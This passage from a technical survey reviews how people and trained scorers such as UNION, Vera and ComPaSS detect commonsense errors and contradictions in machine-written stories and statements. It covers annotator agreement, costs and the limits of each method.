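Dou and colleagues paid each worker $40 to take a training course with a test. Workers could earn 50 points for ten marking exercises, 30 for ten multiple-choice questions, and 20 for finding errors in a full paragraph that had seven known errors. They needed 90 points to pass. A worker who found five of the seven errors got full marks for the paragraph.

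Ten workers who had passed then read each paragraph, and each worker was paid $3.50 per paragraph. About 1,300 paragraphs yielded 13,000 annotations, one per reader per paragraph, with more than 41,000 marked spans in total.

The paragraphs were only 80 to 145 tokens long. Dou and colleagues kept them short because longer texts are harder for crowd workers to assess and introduce errors of larger narrative scope. A paragraph of that length can easily contain an impossible event, so the commonsense results probably apply to stories to some extent. The contradiction results apply much less, because the two conflicting passages are never more than a few sentences apart. A reader who catches such a conflict may still miss a change in a character's eye colour between chapters.

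Readers also flag different problems in news than in fiction. In 50 of GPT-3's paragraphs, the ten readers made more than 1,200 marks on average, of which about 480 were "needs Google", 61 were self-contradictions and 39 were commonsense errors.

### What the readers found in 2021

Dou and colleagues compared text from four models with the original articles. GPT-2 Small had 117 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-2 XL and Grover, which was trained on news, each had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. All four are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

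Commonsense errors, incoherence and encyclopedic errors became rarer as the models grew, and human writers made the fewest of all three. Grammar, math and off-prompt errors stopped declining before GPT-3.

GPT-2 Small contradicted itself less than most of the larger models, and the rate dropped again only in the human articles. Dou and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2 Small being too incoherent to make many clear claims, which left it little to contradict. A low count of contradictions is therefore a good sign only if the text makes sense.

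The sampling settings mattered as much as the model. Dou and colleagues tried GPT-3 with 14 combinations of temperature, top-p and a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's raw score each time the token appears:

new score = old score − (number of earlier appearances × penalty)

With the frequency penalty and temperature both at 1, the odds of a token that has already appeared three times fall about twentyfold. At temperature 0 with no penalty, GPT-3 did worse than GPT-2 XL, a model less than a hundredth of its size. At temperature 0 with the full penalty, readers marked about as few errors in GPT-3's text as in the human articles. Without the penalty, more random sampling made GPT-3's text more off-topic but less repetitive.

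Readers marked GPT-3's text and the human articles about equally often, but more of the marks on GPT-3's text were real errors. One of the researchers checked 160 marks by hand, half from GPT-3's best setting and half from the human articles. After weighting the marks by type, they estimated that 48 per cent of those on GPT-3's text were legitimate, compared with 9 per cent on the human text. On those estimates, GPT-3 made roughly five times as many real errors. People who are paid to look for errors will mark something, so the better the text is, the larger the share of their marks that are false alarms. Raw counts of marks on a 2026 model's prose would probably be misleading for the same reason.

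### One reader against nine

Dou and colleagues also measured how much a single reader finds by checking each reader's marks, token by token, against the combined marks of the other nine. For comparison, they trained a classifier on 1,063 of the paragraphs and tested it on 100 others against the combined marks of all ten readers. The classifier labelled every span of up to 30 tokens with an error type or "no error".

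| Type | One reader: precision | One reader: recall | Classifier: precision | Classifier: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Off-prompt | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Incoherent | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Bad math | 0.72 | 0.14 | none marked | 0 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Grammar and usage | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.22 | 0.03 | none marked | 0 |
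| Commonsense | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

The readers did worst on commonsense errors. On average, one reader marked only 2 per cent of the tokens that the other nine had marked as commonsense errors. The classifier's commonsense marks were mostly right, with a precision of 0.77, but it missed 94 per cent of what the readers had marked. More than nine in ten of the tokens it marked as self-contradictions were marked wrongly.

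These figures measure overlap with other readers, not accuracy. If only one reader notices a real error, the mark lowers that reader's precision. If two readers mark the same words but one chooses "commonsense" and the other "incoherent", both readers' scores fall. A single reader's true recall is therefore probably higher than 0.02, but nobody can say how much higher without a list of the real errors.

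Even so, a single reader is likely to miss many errors. Readers have to compare the text with facts that aren't on the page to catch commonsense errors, and remember earlier sentences to catch contradictions. They also fill in events that the text leaves out. Someone who reads about a flat tyre and then a drive to a party may imagine the missing wheel change without noticing.

### Ten readers

Adding readers helps catch more errors. Suppose each reader catches a given error with probability 0.15, about the recall for incoherence in the table. If ten readers work independently, they all miss it with probability 0.85¹⁰, or 0.20, so at least one catches it with probability 0.80. With a catch rate of 0.02, ten readers would find only 18 per cent of errors, and it would take about 80 readers to find 80 per cent.

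The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to see. Suppose instead that a text has 100 errors, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. Each reader catches an obvious error with probability 0.55 and a subtle one with probability 0.05, so the average is still 0.15. Ten readers will find practically all of the obvious errors but only about 32 of the subtle ones, or 52 in total, instead of the 80 they would find if all errors were equally easy to see. Most of what the extra readers find is the same 20 obvious errors.

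For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had language models write three summaries of each of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit. Three freelancers then checked every summary sentence for statements that the story didn't support. This is similar to looking for continuity errors, except that readers compare a summary with its story rather than later parts of a story with earlier ones. The freelancers agreed closely, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They found 35 of the 96 summaries flawed.

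The researchers then read the summaries themselves and had a third group read them with suggestions from GPT-4. After merging the results and discarding false alarms, they had 60 flawed summaries. All three groups found the same 20, most of which got core events wrong. The freelancers missed 25 of the other 40, whose errors tended to involve small details.

In one story, a man turns down a woman's advances, and his husband then calls her a Karen. One summary wrongly says the same man turned her down and called her a Karen, and only the group given GPT-4's suggestions caught the error. The freelancers agreed so well partly because they missed the same errors.

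### Measuring agreement

Agreement scores can also be inflated by arithmetic. If two readers each mark 1 per cent of the words at random, they agree on 98 per cent of the words, nearly all of them unmarked. A useful score therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random readers then score zero.

Dou and colleagues published scores for agreement between readers of 0.71 or higher for every error type, including 0.88 for commonsense. In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) pointed out that these scores were not corrected for chance. They recalculated agreement with the correction, using three randomly chosen readers, and got an average of 0.14 across all error types.

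Another measure in the Scarecrow data avoids this problem. A second reader also marked 61 per cent of the tokens that at least one of the ten readers marked as off-prompt, compared with 26 per cent for self-contradictions and 20 per cent for commonsense errors. If every commonsense mark were a real error and the readers were independent, the 20 per cent figure would mean that each reader catches just under 5 per cent of such errors and all ten together catch less than 40 per cent.

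SNaC applies a similar scheme to longer texts. Goyal and colleagues collected about 9,600 annotations on 160 machine-written summaries of books and films, most 35 to 40 sentences long. Three readers read each summary two to four sentences at a time, judging each segment against everything before it. They looked for four coherence errors (characters who appear without introduction, missing references to events or objects, abrupt changes of scene, and inconsistencies) and three language errors. The scheme grouped obvious commonsense errors with bad grammar.

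Crowd workers agreed more when they marked specific errors than when they rated a whole summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Their agreement was only 0.19 on the ratings but 0.69 on which segments had a coherence error, and three of the researchers reached 0.90 on the segments. The overall ratings were also slightly more closely related to language errors than to coherence errors. This fits earlier work, cited in the evaluation survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), which found that crowd workers tend to judge a text more by its form than its content.

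Readers still found it hard to agree on inconsistencies. When one crowd worker marked a token as part of an unintroduced character, another did so 67 per cent of the time. For inconsistencies the figure was 14 per cent, or 23 per cent after Goyal and colleagues merged overlapping marks. The researchers themselves, using the scheme they had designed, reached only 20 per cent, or 37 per cent after merging. Their trained classifier was about as good as a single reader at finding unintroduced characters, but it found 1 per cent of the inconsistencies, which they attribute to too few training examples.

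Goyal and colleagues warn that summaries and stories go wrong in different ways. When they had GPT-3 write 500-word stories, it introduced nearly all its characters properly, and the main fault was repetition. One of the stories they print also has a continuity error that they don't mention. A painter called Fenwick sells a picture and repays a loan from Mr Morrison, but when Morrison later comes to collect the loan, Fenwick still owes it, with interest.

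### Whose common sense?

Even attentive readers can disagree about what is plausible. One Scarecrow reader marked a sentence as a commonsense error because it didn't seem logical for a Sicilian restaurant to have Chinese take-out. Another found it hard to believe that one person had homeschooled 50,000 people. Almost anyone would accept the second complaint, but many people have eaten at restaurants that mix cuisines and might reject the first.

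*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) treats this kind of variation as part of common sense itself. It defines common sense as the beliefs that members of a community share, and measures it by how far they agree. By that definition, a statement that splits readers evenly isn't a clear violation, and taking the majority's answer hides the disagreement. The choice of readers also matters. Ten readers in Ohio may be the wrong people to judge a story set in Palermo, because they may not share the beliefs of people who live there. A detector trained on their majority labels would learn to flag whatever most of them found odd.

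Readers can also agree on where a problem is but not on what it is. When three writers edited the same model-written paragraph, two of them marked the same phrase, about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One called it a cliché and the other unnecessary exposition, and both descriptions fit.

### Crowds, editors and novelists

The choice of readers can greatly change the result. Before their main study, Subbiah and colleagues asked four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, and four freelancers from Upwork to judge every summary. The Mechanical Turk workers judged 97 per cent of the summaries sound and the freelancers judged 64 per cent sound, but by the final count only 37.5 per cent were.

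Some crowd workers barely read the text. *STORIUM* (2020) describes an experiment in which workers rated model-written passages for a storytelling game. The workers' agreement was very low, even on whether the passages were fluent. The recorded time of ten minutes per task looked reasonable, but workers were accepting several tasks at once, waiting a few minutes, and then submitting them in quick succession. Most hadn't read the earlier parts of the story, which they needed to find continuity errors.

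Trained readers notice differences that crowd workers miss. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes a 2021 experiment by Karpinska and colleagues in which crowd workers who rated human and machine-written stories separately showed no preference for the human ones, while English teachers clearly preferred them.

Professionals tend to look for bad style, though, and may not report commonsense errors or contradictions. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had 18 writers with creative-writing training edit 1,057 model-written paragraphs, most of them literary fiction. The writers made 8,035 edits and sorted them into seven categories, such as cliché, purple prose and awkward wording. The category closest to continuity errors was inconsistent tense. The writers could also choose "other", but used it only ten times.

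These results don't show that the paragraphs had almost no errors of sense. The categories came from an earlier round in which eight writers named faults freely, and only categories raised by at least four of them were kept. Writers given a list of stylistic faults would naturally look for those. The paragraphs averaged 205 words, which leaves little room for a plot to contradict itself.

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and the overlap between their marks averaged 0.57. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others about six. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, found a similar pattern when three professional copy-editors marked generic or low-quality writing in news articles and answers to questions. In the articles, 64 to 80 per cent of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages another had marked. But the editors'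 agreement on whether a whole text was slop was close to zero after correcting for chance. This is another reason to ask readers for specific errors instead of an overall verdict.

The author of a human story knows best what is true in it, so Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reading Subtext* (2024), had nine skilled writers judge machine-written summaries of their own unpublished stories. A story written by a model has no human author with that knowledge.

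### The price, and help from models

The Scarecrow annotations cost about $46,000 at $3.50 each, not counting the annotators' training. At that rate, annotating an 80,000-word novel split into similar paragraphs would cost roughly $2,800 with one reader and $28,000 with ten, but no reader would compare chapters.

Copy-editing is cheaper. Shaib and colleagues paid editors $35 to $45 an hour, and an editor needed 10 to 15 minutes for an article of about 870 words. At that pace, copy-editing the same novel would take one editor 15 to 23 hours and cost about $540 to $1,030. Checking continuity would take longer because the editor would have to keep turning back to earlier pages.

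A cheaper approach is to have a model suggest errors and a person check them. The STORYSUMM readers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 50 of the 60 flawed summaries, more than either the freelancers or the researchers found without help. They also flagged 15 sound summaries, because a suggestion can be persuasive even when it is wrong. In one story, a woman curses a man through his daughter, who has to live with the curse. GPT-4 wrongly suggested that calling the daughter a victim was an error, and the readers agreed.

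People can also check a judge model's reports on a long story. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) describes such a check on stories of 20 and 100 pages. The researchers took a sample of the model's editorial marks, read the relevant part of the story, and decided whether each mark was justified. They generally agreed with the model. This method tests the judge's precision but not its recall, because people don't read the pages where it reported nothing.

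Testing recall requires people to look for errors themselves, so the result depends on how many they find. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers confirmed five errors across 36 long stories. The judge model caught four of the five and reported four more, which counted as false alarms because the readers hadn't confirmed them. Some of those four may have been real errors that the readers missed, just as the STORYSUMM freelancers missed 25 of the 60 flawed summaries.

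## Models trained to score stories and statements for plausibility

Having ten people read every story is expensive, so researchers have trained fairly small models to do some of the checking. These models take a text and return a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher when the text makes more sense. One type scores whole stories and is trained on stories that a program has deliberately damaged. Another gives a single statement a plausibility score, which measures how well the statement fits common sense.

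### Learning from damaged stories

Guan and Huang (2020) examined 381 unreasonable five-sentence stories by several models, including a version of GPT-2, before training their scorer, *UNION*. Seven annotators labelled the faults in each story. Conflicting logic was again the most common fault, in 67.5 per cent of the stories. Poor coherence, where the main plot makes sense but the story includes unrelated things, appeared in 56.2 per cent, chaotic scenes in 50.4 per cent, repeated plots in 44.1 per cent and other faults in 12.9 per cent. About three-quarters of the stories had more than one kind of fault.

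Guan and Huang then wrote a program that adds faults like these to stories written by people. The examples below all come from a story about Ken, who goes jogging one morning.

| Damage | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeats up to four words in a row, or repeats a sentence in place of the next one | The weather is "crisp and cool and cool" |
| Substitution | Replaces 15 per cent of the keywords with opposites or, failing that, random words of the same part of speech; or brings in a sentence from another story | "Ken felt good and energetic" becomes "Ken felt bad and energetic" |
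| Reordering | Shuffles the sentences | The extra miles come before Ken's decision to keep jogging |
| Negation | Adds or removes "not" | Ken "did not go" the extra miles |

Half the damaged stories get one kind of damage, and the rest get two, three or all four. The program picks reordering most often and repetition least often.

UNION, the scorer that learns from these stories, uses BERT, an older Google language model that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers). One vector, v, represents the whole story. UNION converts it into a score:

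ŷ = σ(w · v + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the values of w and b, and the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score ŷ is the estimated probability that the story is an undamaged human one. If y is 1 for an original story and 0 for a damaged one, training tries to reduce this loss:

classification loss = −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)

A damaged story has a loss of 2.30 if the model scores it 0.9 but only 0.11 if the model scores it 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

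UNION is also trained to reconstruct the original story from the damaged one. The reconstruction loss is the negative log of the probability that UNION gives to the correct original word, averaged over all the words. The total loss is the classification loss plus 0.1 times the reconstruction loss. This second task encourages the model to locate the damage. When a test story contained "we had a great time" twice in a row, UNION kept the first sentence and deleted most of the second.

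UNION can be trained without hand-marked errors, whereas the Scarecrow span classifier needed paragraphs that ten readers had marked. Guan and Huang trained one version of UNION on about 88,000 everyday five-sentence stories from ROCStories and another on about 273,000 stories from WritingPrompts. They cut the WritingPrompts stories, which come from an online forum, to roughly 200 words each.

They compared both versions' scores for new machine-written stories with human judgments. The usual measure is Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no such relationship. UNION reached 0.37 on both collections. On the five-sentence stories, BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human-written version, reached 0.03, and a scorer trained partly on human ratings reached 0.23. Without the reconstruction task, UNION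 fell to 0.31 on these stories.

Guan and Huang also trained a classifier to distinguish human-written stories from real machine-written ones, but its correlation on the five-sentence stories was only 0.04. This training labels every machine-written story as bad, including the good ones. The classifier can also tell the two kinds of story apart by learning patterns specific to particular models.

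UNION's scores sometimes differ greatly from human ratings. It gave the top score of 1.00 to a story about a successful lawyer who had never had a college degree and then decided to major in philosophy. Annotators gave that story an average of 0.14. UNION gave 0.00 to a sensible story about a woman who burns herself on a coffee pot and becomes more careful, while the annotators gave it 0.86.

Guan and Huang suspect that the second kind of mistake comes from damaged stories that still make sense. For example, a volunteer firefighter can take a first responder's course before or after the rest of his training, so his story still makes sense when those two sentences are swapped. The program still labels the swapped version as damaged, so UNION learns to give sound stories low scores.

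### Testing the scorers

*OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is a larger test of UNION and similar scorers. Five systems wrote 2,000 stories, half from ROCStories openings and half from WritingPrompts prompts, and five people rated each story from 1 to 5. Raters saw the five systems' stories alongside a human-written one and a deliberately damaged one. The researchers rejected a rater's answers if they gave the human story less than 4 or the damaged one more than 2. This removed 39 per cent of the answers for the short ROCStories stories and 75 per cent for the longer WritingPrompts ones.

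The filter probably removed many careless raters, but it may also have made UNION look better than it is, because it kept raters who prefer human-written stories to damaged ones, and UNION was trained to make the same distinction.

Even so, UNION's correlation with the ratings was only 0.41 on the short stories and 0.33 on the longer ones, so its scores account for about 17 and 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings. When Guan and colleagues looked at each system's stories separately, the correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.32 for short stories and between 0.02 and 0.15 for longer ones. Much of the overall correlation therefore seems to come from telling weaker systems from stronger ones. UNION would be little help in finding the flawed stories among many by the same model.

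UNION was better at detecting obvious faults. Among the short stories, its correlation was 0.47 for separating chaotic stories from good ones and 0.45 for repetitive stories, but 0.21 for stories with conflicting logic and 0.20 for those with unrelated events. The result for conflicting logic could be due to chance, because it is based on just 39 flawed stories.

For a more controlled test, the researchers added one kind of fault at a time to human-written stories. In one example, they changed "Halloween" to "Christmas" in a story where Jack is excited to go trick-or-treating. They also made harmless changes, such as typos in less than 2 per cent of the words. The table shows how strongly UNION's scores separated the original stories from the altered ones. High numbers are good in every row except the last, where the ideal is zero.

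| Change to the story | Short stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase or sentence | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Sentence repeated in other words | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Characters swapped | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Commonsense violation | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Opposite word, or "not" added or removed | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Unrelated word or sentence | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Events in the wrong order | 0.18 | 0.05 |
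| Typing errors (harmless) | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The mix of original and altered stories varies from row to row, which affects the correlations somewhat, but the pattern is clear. In the short stories, UNION's scores responded more strongly to typing errors than to any real fault. They barely responded to reversed causes in the longer stories, even though reordered sentences were the most common damage in its training data. UNION did fairly well on commonsense violations, perhaps partly because the researchers created them by swapping single words. A model can detect that "Christmas" and "trick-or-treating" rarely appear together without knowing anything about either.

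UNION also transferred poorly between the two collections. A version trained on the forum stories reached a correlation of 0.21 on the everyday stories, about half that of the version trained on everyday stories. According to the survey *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), most benchmarks for story evaluation draw on these two collections, so a good result on them is little evidence of how well a model would evaluate novels, or even longer short stories.

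### Artificial and real errors

Other work also suggests that artificially introduced errors are a poor substitute for real ones. *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (2020) tested models that had learned to tell original documents from shuffled ones. How well they did this correlated only slightly with how well they judged real machine translations and summaries. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), another survey, cites a study by Steen and Markert that also found low correlations with human judgments of summaries.

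In the most direct comparison, Goyal and colleagues trained the same language model on three different sets of examples of incoherence for SNaC, their project on summaries of books and films. For one artificial set, they deleted the sentence that first mentioned a person or thing, so that a later mention had no introduction. For the other, they replaced the next sentence of a summary with one from later in the same summary. The third set had about 4,200 examples from the human annotations.

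The models trained on human marks were best at finding incoherent sentences. Those trained on artificial examples did worse, but still better than GPT-2's word probabilities. The comparison somewhat favours the human marks, because the test labels came from the same annotation project. The most common fault in these summaries was mentioning a character who had not been introduced, which is rare in AI-written stories, so a model trained on them would not necessarily be good at finding errors such as a dead man attending a dinner party.

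Damaged text can be used to score stories without training a classifier. In *DeltaScore*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) damaged a story and measured how much its probability fell under a language model, on the theory that it would fall more for a good story than for a bad one. They expected different kinds of damage to measure different qualities, such as fluency or logic, but were surprised to find that one kind worked well for several qualities at once. This is convenient for rating stories, but it means that a low score doesn't show what is wrong with the story.

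*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) adds a useful control to tests with artificial damage. It applies nine kinds of damage to the same sample texts, including contradictions, reversed causes and shuffled sentences, and also makes harmless paraphrases. It then subtracts a measure's reaction to the paraphrases from its reaction to the damage:

Δz = z(damaged) − z(paraphrased)

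Both changes are in units of the measure's normal variation between two sets of human texts. If a measure changes by 6 units for reversed causes and by 5 for paraphrases, only 1 unit is due to the reversal itself. UNION's sensitivity to typing errors shows why a control such as paraphrasing is needed.

### Scoring one statement

A story scorer gives one number for the whole text, which doesn't help an editor find the bad sentence. *VERA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Vera, a model that scores a single statement instead. The statement has to make sense without context, be objectively right or wrong, and be something people can judge by common sense. "Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia" doesn't qualify, because judging it takes encyclopedic knowledge. Vera treats a statement as correct if it scores above 0.5 and incorrect if it scores below 0.5.

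Commonsense statements are seldom labeled as correct or incorrect, so Liu and colleagues made about 7 million labeled statements from existing collections. About 400,000 came from 19 sets of test questions. For example, a question about where people keep milk cold, with the choices fridge, oven, kettle and drawer, becomes one true statement and three false ones. For nine of the sets, the researchers added wrong answers generated by a small language model. The model generated 50 answers to a question, and the researchers kept the three to which it assigned the lowest probabilities, provided each was below 0.15.

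The other statements, more than 6 million, came from two databases of everyday knowledge. A program produced false statements by replacing the subject of a true one with random subjects from the same database. It might turn "Penguins live in cold places" into "Cacti live in cold places", which is false, or into "Seals live in cold places", which is true but would be labelled false. Because of such errors, Liu and colleagues trained Vera on the databases first and on the cleaner test questions afterwards, which worked better than mixing the two.

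Vera uses part of T5, another Google language model, with about 5 billion parameters. It turns a statement into a vector h, then into a single number z called a logit, and finally into a score s = σ(z). Training combines three losses. The binary loss has the same form as UNION's classification loss and treats each statement separately:

L_bin = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

The multi-class loss compares the statements made from the same question, exactly one of which is correct:

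L_mc = −log [exp(z_correct) / Σ exp(z_c)]

The sum covers all the statements in the group. Suppose the milk statements have logits of 2 for the fridge, 0 for the drawer and −1 each for the oven and the kettle. The fridge statement's share is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 0.37 + 0.37), or 0.81, and the loss is 0.21. Adding 5 to all four logits would leave this loss unchanged, but Vera would then classify every statement as true, so Vera still needs the binary loss.

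The contrastive loss works on the vectors. For each statement, P is the set of other statements in the training batch with the same label (true or false), and N is the set with the opposite label:

L_con = −log [Σ_P exp(cos(h, h_k)/τ) / Σ_(P and N) exp(cos(h, h_k)/τ)]

Here h_k is the vector of another statement, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Minimizing the loss moves true statements closer to other true ones and further from false ones. The constant τ is 0.05, so a statement with a similarity of 0.9 counts about seven times as much as one with 0.8. The total loss is L_bin + L_mc + 0.1 × L_con. When Liu and colleagues left out the contrastive loss, Vera did worse mainly on kinds of questions it hadn't trained on.

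### Calibration

A plausibility score is more useful if it is an accurate probability, so that about 80 per cent of the statements scoring about 0.8 are true. To check this, Liu and colleagues sorted statements into ten groups by score. They measured the gap between each group's average score and its share of true statements, then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Vera was overconfident. Liu and colleagues corrected this by dividing every logit by a constant T, called a temperature, before converting it to a score. For example, a logit of 2 normally gives a score of σ(2) = 0.88, but with T = 2 the logit becomes 1 and the score falls to σ(1) = 0.73. They chose the T that minimised the average gap between confidence and accuracy on held-out questions, and the gap was then at most 3 per cent on the main benchmarks.

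Dividing a logit by T never changes its sign, so no score crosses 0.5. Calibration therefore lowers Vera's confidence in its wrong predictions but doesn't correct any of them.

### Fifty-four statements

Liu and colleagues also tested Vera on 27 commonsense mistakes by ChatGPT that people had reported online, and on the corrected versions they wrote for each one. Vera detected the mistakes with 91 per cent precision and 74 per cent recall, for an F1 of 82 per cent.

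One of the mistakes was a claim that a marble would sink in mercury because it is less dense. Vera scored this claim 0.04 and the corrected version 0.96. It gave 0.86 to the claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse the next day, although the two are always about two weeks apart. It also scored the claim that a triangle can have a diagonal as plausible.

Judging from the percentages, Vera flagged 22 statements, 20 of them real errors, and missed 7 other errors. The two false alarms must be the corrected statements about the eclipse and the triangle, which scored 0.48 and 0.28. Both say that something is impossible, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that negation and paraphrase can cause Vera to make mistakes.

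With only 27 errors in the test, Vera's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 87 per cent. The sample is also unusual because people post mistakes that are striking or funny, and because half the statements were wrong, while errors are much rarer in a story. If Vera performed the same way on a story of 100 sentences, 2 of them with commonsense errors, it would catch one or two of the errors but also flag about 7 of the 98 sound sentences, since it wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 corrected statements in the test. Its precision would drop from 91 to about 17 per cent.

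### Training on changed words

A scorer can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, it might reject "Mr. July ordered wires for dinner at a Chinese restaurant" because of the odd name and not because nobody eats wires. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation*, tried to prevent this with a method called CCSG. It has four steps:

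1. Calculate how much each important word contributes to the model's score.
2. Replace the words that contribute most with similar words, and treat the new statement as false.
3. Make a second version of the original by randomly switching off about 5 per cent of the model's internal values while it reads the statement, and treat this version as true.
4. Train the model with a contrastive loss like Vera's, so that it places the original close to the true version and far from the false one.

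In an example about Mr. July's dinner, the training shifted weight from "Mr. July" and "at" to "noodles", "dinner" and "restaurant". The second step is risky because replacing a word with a similar one may leave the statement true. "People eat noodles for dinner" could become "People eat pasta for dinner", and the model would learn that this is false. The researchers say that the generated examples may add noise.

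The paper reports an average accuracy of 87.5 per cent over nine question sets for its new method, compared with 84.4 for Vera. Vera did better on a set that asks which of two statements makes sense, scoring 97.8 to the new method's 92.8. The comparison may also be unfair, because the paper's formula for accuracy counts each statement separately, while most of Vera's figures measure how often it picked the best answer from a group. On a set where seven out of eight statements are false, a model that rejected every statement would score 87.5 per cent by the paper's formula without identifying the best answer to any question.

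### Measuring a shift in meaning

*Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no new training. People tend to leave out what everyone knows, so adding an obvious detail should hardly change what a sentence means. "There is a black penguin" means nearly the same as "There is a penguin", whereas "There is a green penguin" is surprising.

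The ComPaSS method starts with a sentence that lacks a detail, such as a penguin's color, and makes one new sentence for each candidate detail. An existing model converts all the sentences into vectors, and ComPaSS ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between their sentences and the original. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the original sentence's vector is (3, 4), the black penguin sentence's is (4, 4) and the green penguin sentence's is (5, 1), the similarities are 0.99 for black and 0.75 for green, so black ranks higher.

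Cui and colleagues tested how well such rankings matched human data on the colours, shapes and materials of objects, and on 55 everyday questions with several reasonable answers. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings are in the same order. EVA-CLIP is a model trained on pictures with captions, and Mistral here is a text model adapted for comparing sentences.

| Method | Colours, first set | Colours, second set | Shapes | Materials | Everyday questions |
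|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| ComPaSS with EVA-CLIP | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| ComPaSS with Mistral | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

EVA-CLIP's advantage on colours and shapes probably comes from being trained on pictures. Writers rarely mention that a sheep is white, but "black sheep" is a common idiom, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overestimated how many sheep are black. ComPaSS with a picture-trained model came closer to the human answers. The choice of model matters a great deal. The correlation on the first set of colours was 0.25 with an ordinary version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and 0.45 with a version trained to compare sentences.

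ComPaSS can only rank alternatives. Cui and colleagues concede that they have no threshold for how large a shift in meaning makes a statement implausible. ComPaSS could rank "spoon" above "candle" as something to stir soup with, but a checker would first have to pick the candle as the detail to test and think of the spoon as an alternative. Good fiction is also full of details that change what a sentence means, and a writer who mentions a green penguin or a black sheep usually does so because it is unusual.

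### Sentences from stories

The story about Marta would pose a different problem for Vera. Nothing in the sentence about her husband, taken alone, would justify a low score. Vera's training also doesn't prepare it to score "She washed her bowl", because common sense can determine whether people wash bowls but not whether an invented woman washed hers.

A person or another model could rewrite each sentence as a general statement, such as "A person can stir boiling soup with a candle", but a poor paraphrase could change the score. Giving Vera the whole story at once would work only for very short stories, because its training cut off every statement at 128 tokens.

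Vera can use some context within that limit. In the Story Cloze Test, which gives the start of a short everyday story and two possible endings, it picked the right ending 98.6 per cent of the time without training on that test. But a story under review has only one ending, and deciding whether a single ending is wrong is much harder than choosing between two.

Fantasy stories are even harder to score. Liu and colleagues say that Vera isn't meant for fictional worlds, though it will still return a score for a sentence from one. CCSG's limitations section also mentions fantasy. A low score for "The dog warned his master about the thieves" would be right for a story set in an ordinary office but wrong for the tale of Kulloo. Training on fantasy wouldn't fully solve this, because the scorer would still need information about the story each sentence comes from.

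UNION takes the whole text as input, but it was trained on particular kinds of stories, and there is no way to give it the rules of a new one. If a story says that spells work only at night, a spell cast at noon is an error. UNION could catch it only by connecting the two passages, and its results on reversed causes give little reason to expect that it would.

### General models against specialists

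In the main results, Vera averaged 82 to 86 per cent accuracy on three groups of tests, compared with 70 to 77 per cent for GPT-4. Most of those tests were multiple choice, and the way they were scored put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. OpenAI's interface didn't supply the probabilities of GPT-4's answers, so Liu and colleagues recorded each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. If GPT-4 said yes to two of the four choices, random noise decided between them. The researchers acknowledge that this may underestimate GPT-4.

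Four of the tests required a true-or-false answer, which is closer to what an error detector does. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Vera | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 81 |
| Spatial Commonsense | 93.4 | 87.2 | 100 |
| StrategyQA | 65.1 | 67.7 | 70 |
| CREAK | 85.2 | 91.1 | 91 |

GPT-4 was already ahead on all four tests in 2023. Its scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that it answered only about 100 questions per test, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. ComPaSS did better against a January 2024 version of GPT-4. In choosing the more plausible of two colours, shapes or materials, its EVA-CLIP version tied with GPT-4 on one set of questions and beat it on the other three by 1 to 5 points.

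Both versions of GPT-4 are long out of date. The best models of late 2026, which get nearly all the questions in Humanity's First Exam right, would almost certainly beat Vera at judging single statements. Testing a current model on Vera's 54 statements would be cheap, but the statements have been public since 2023, so the model may have trained on them.

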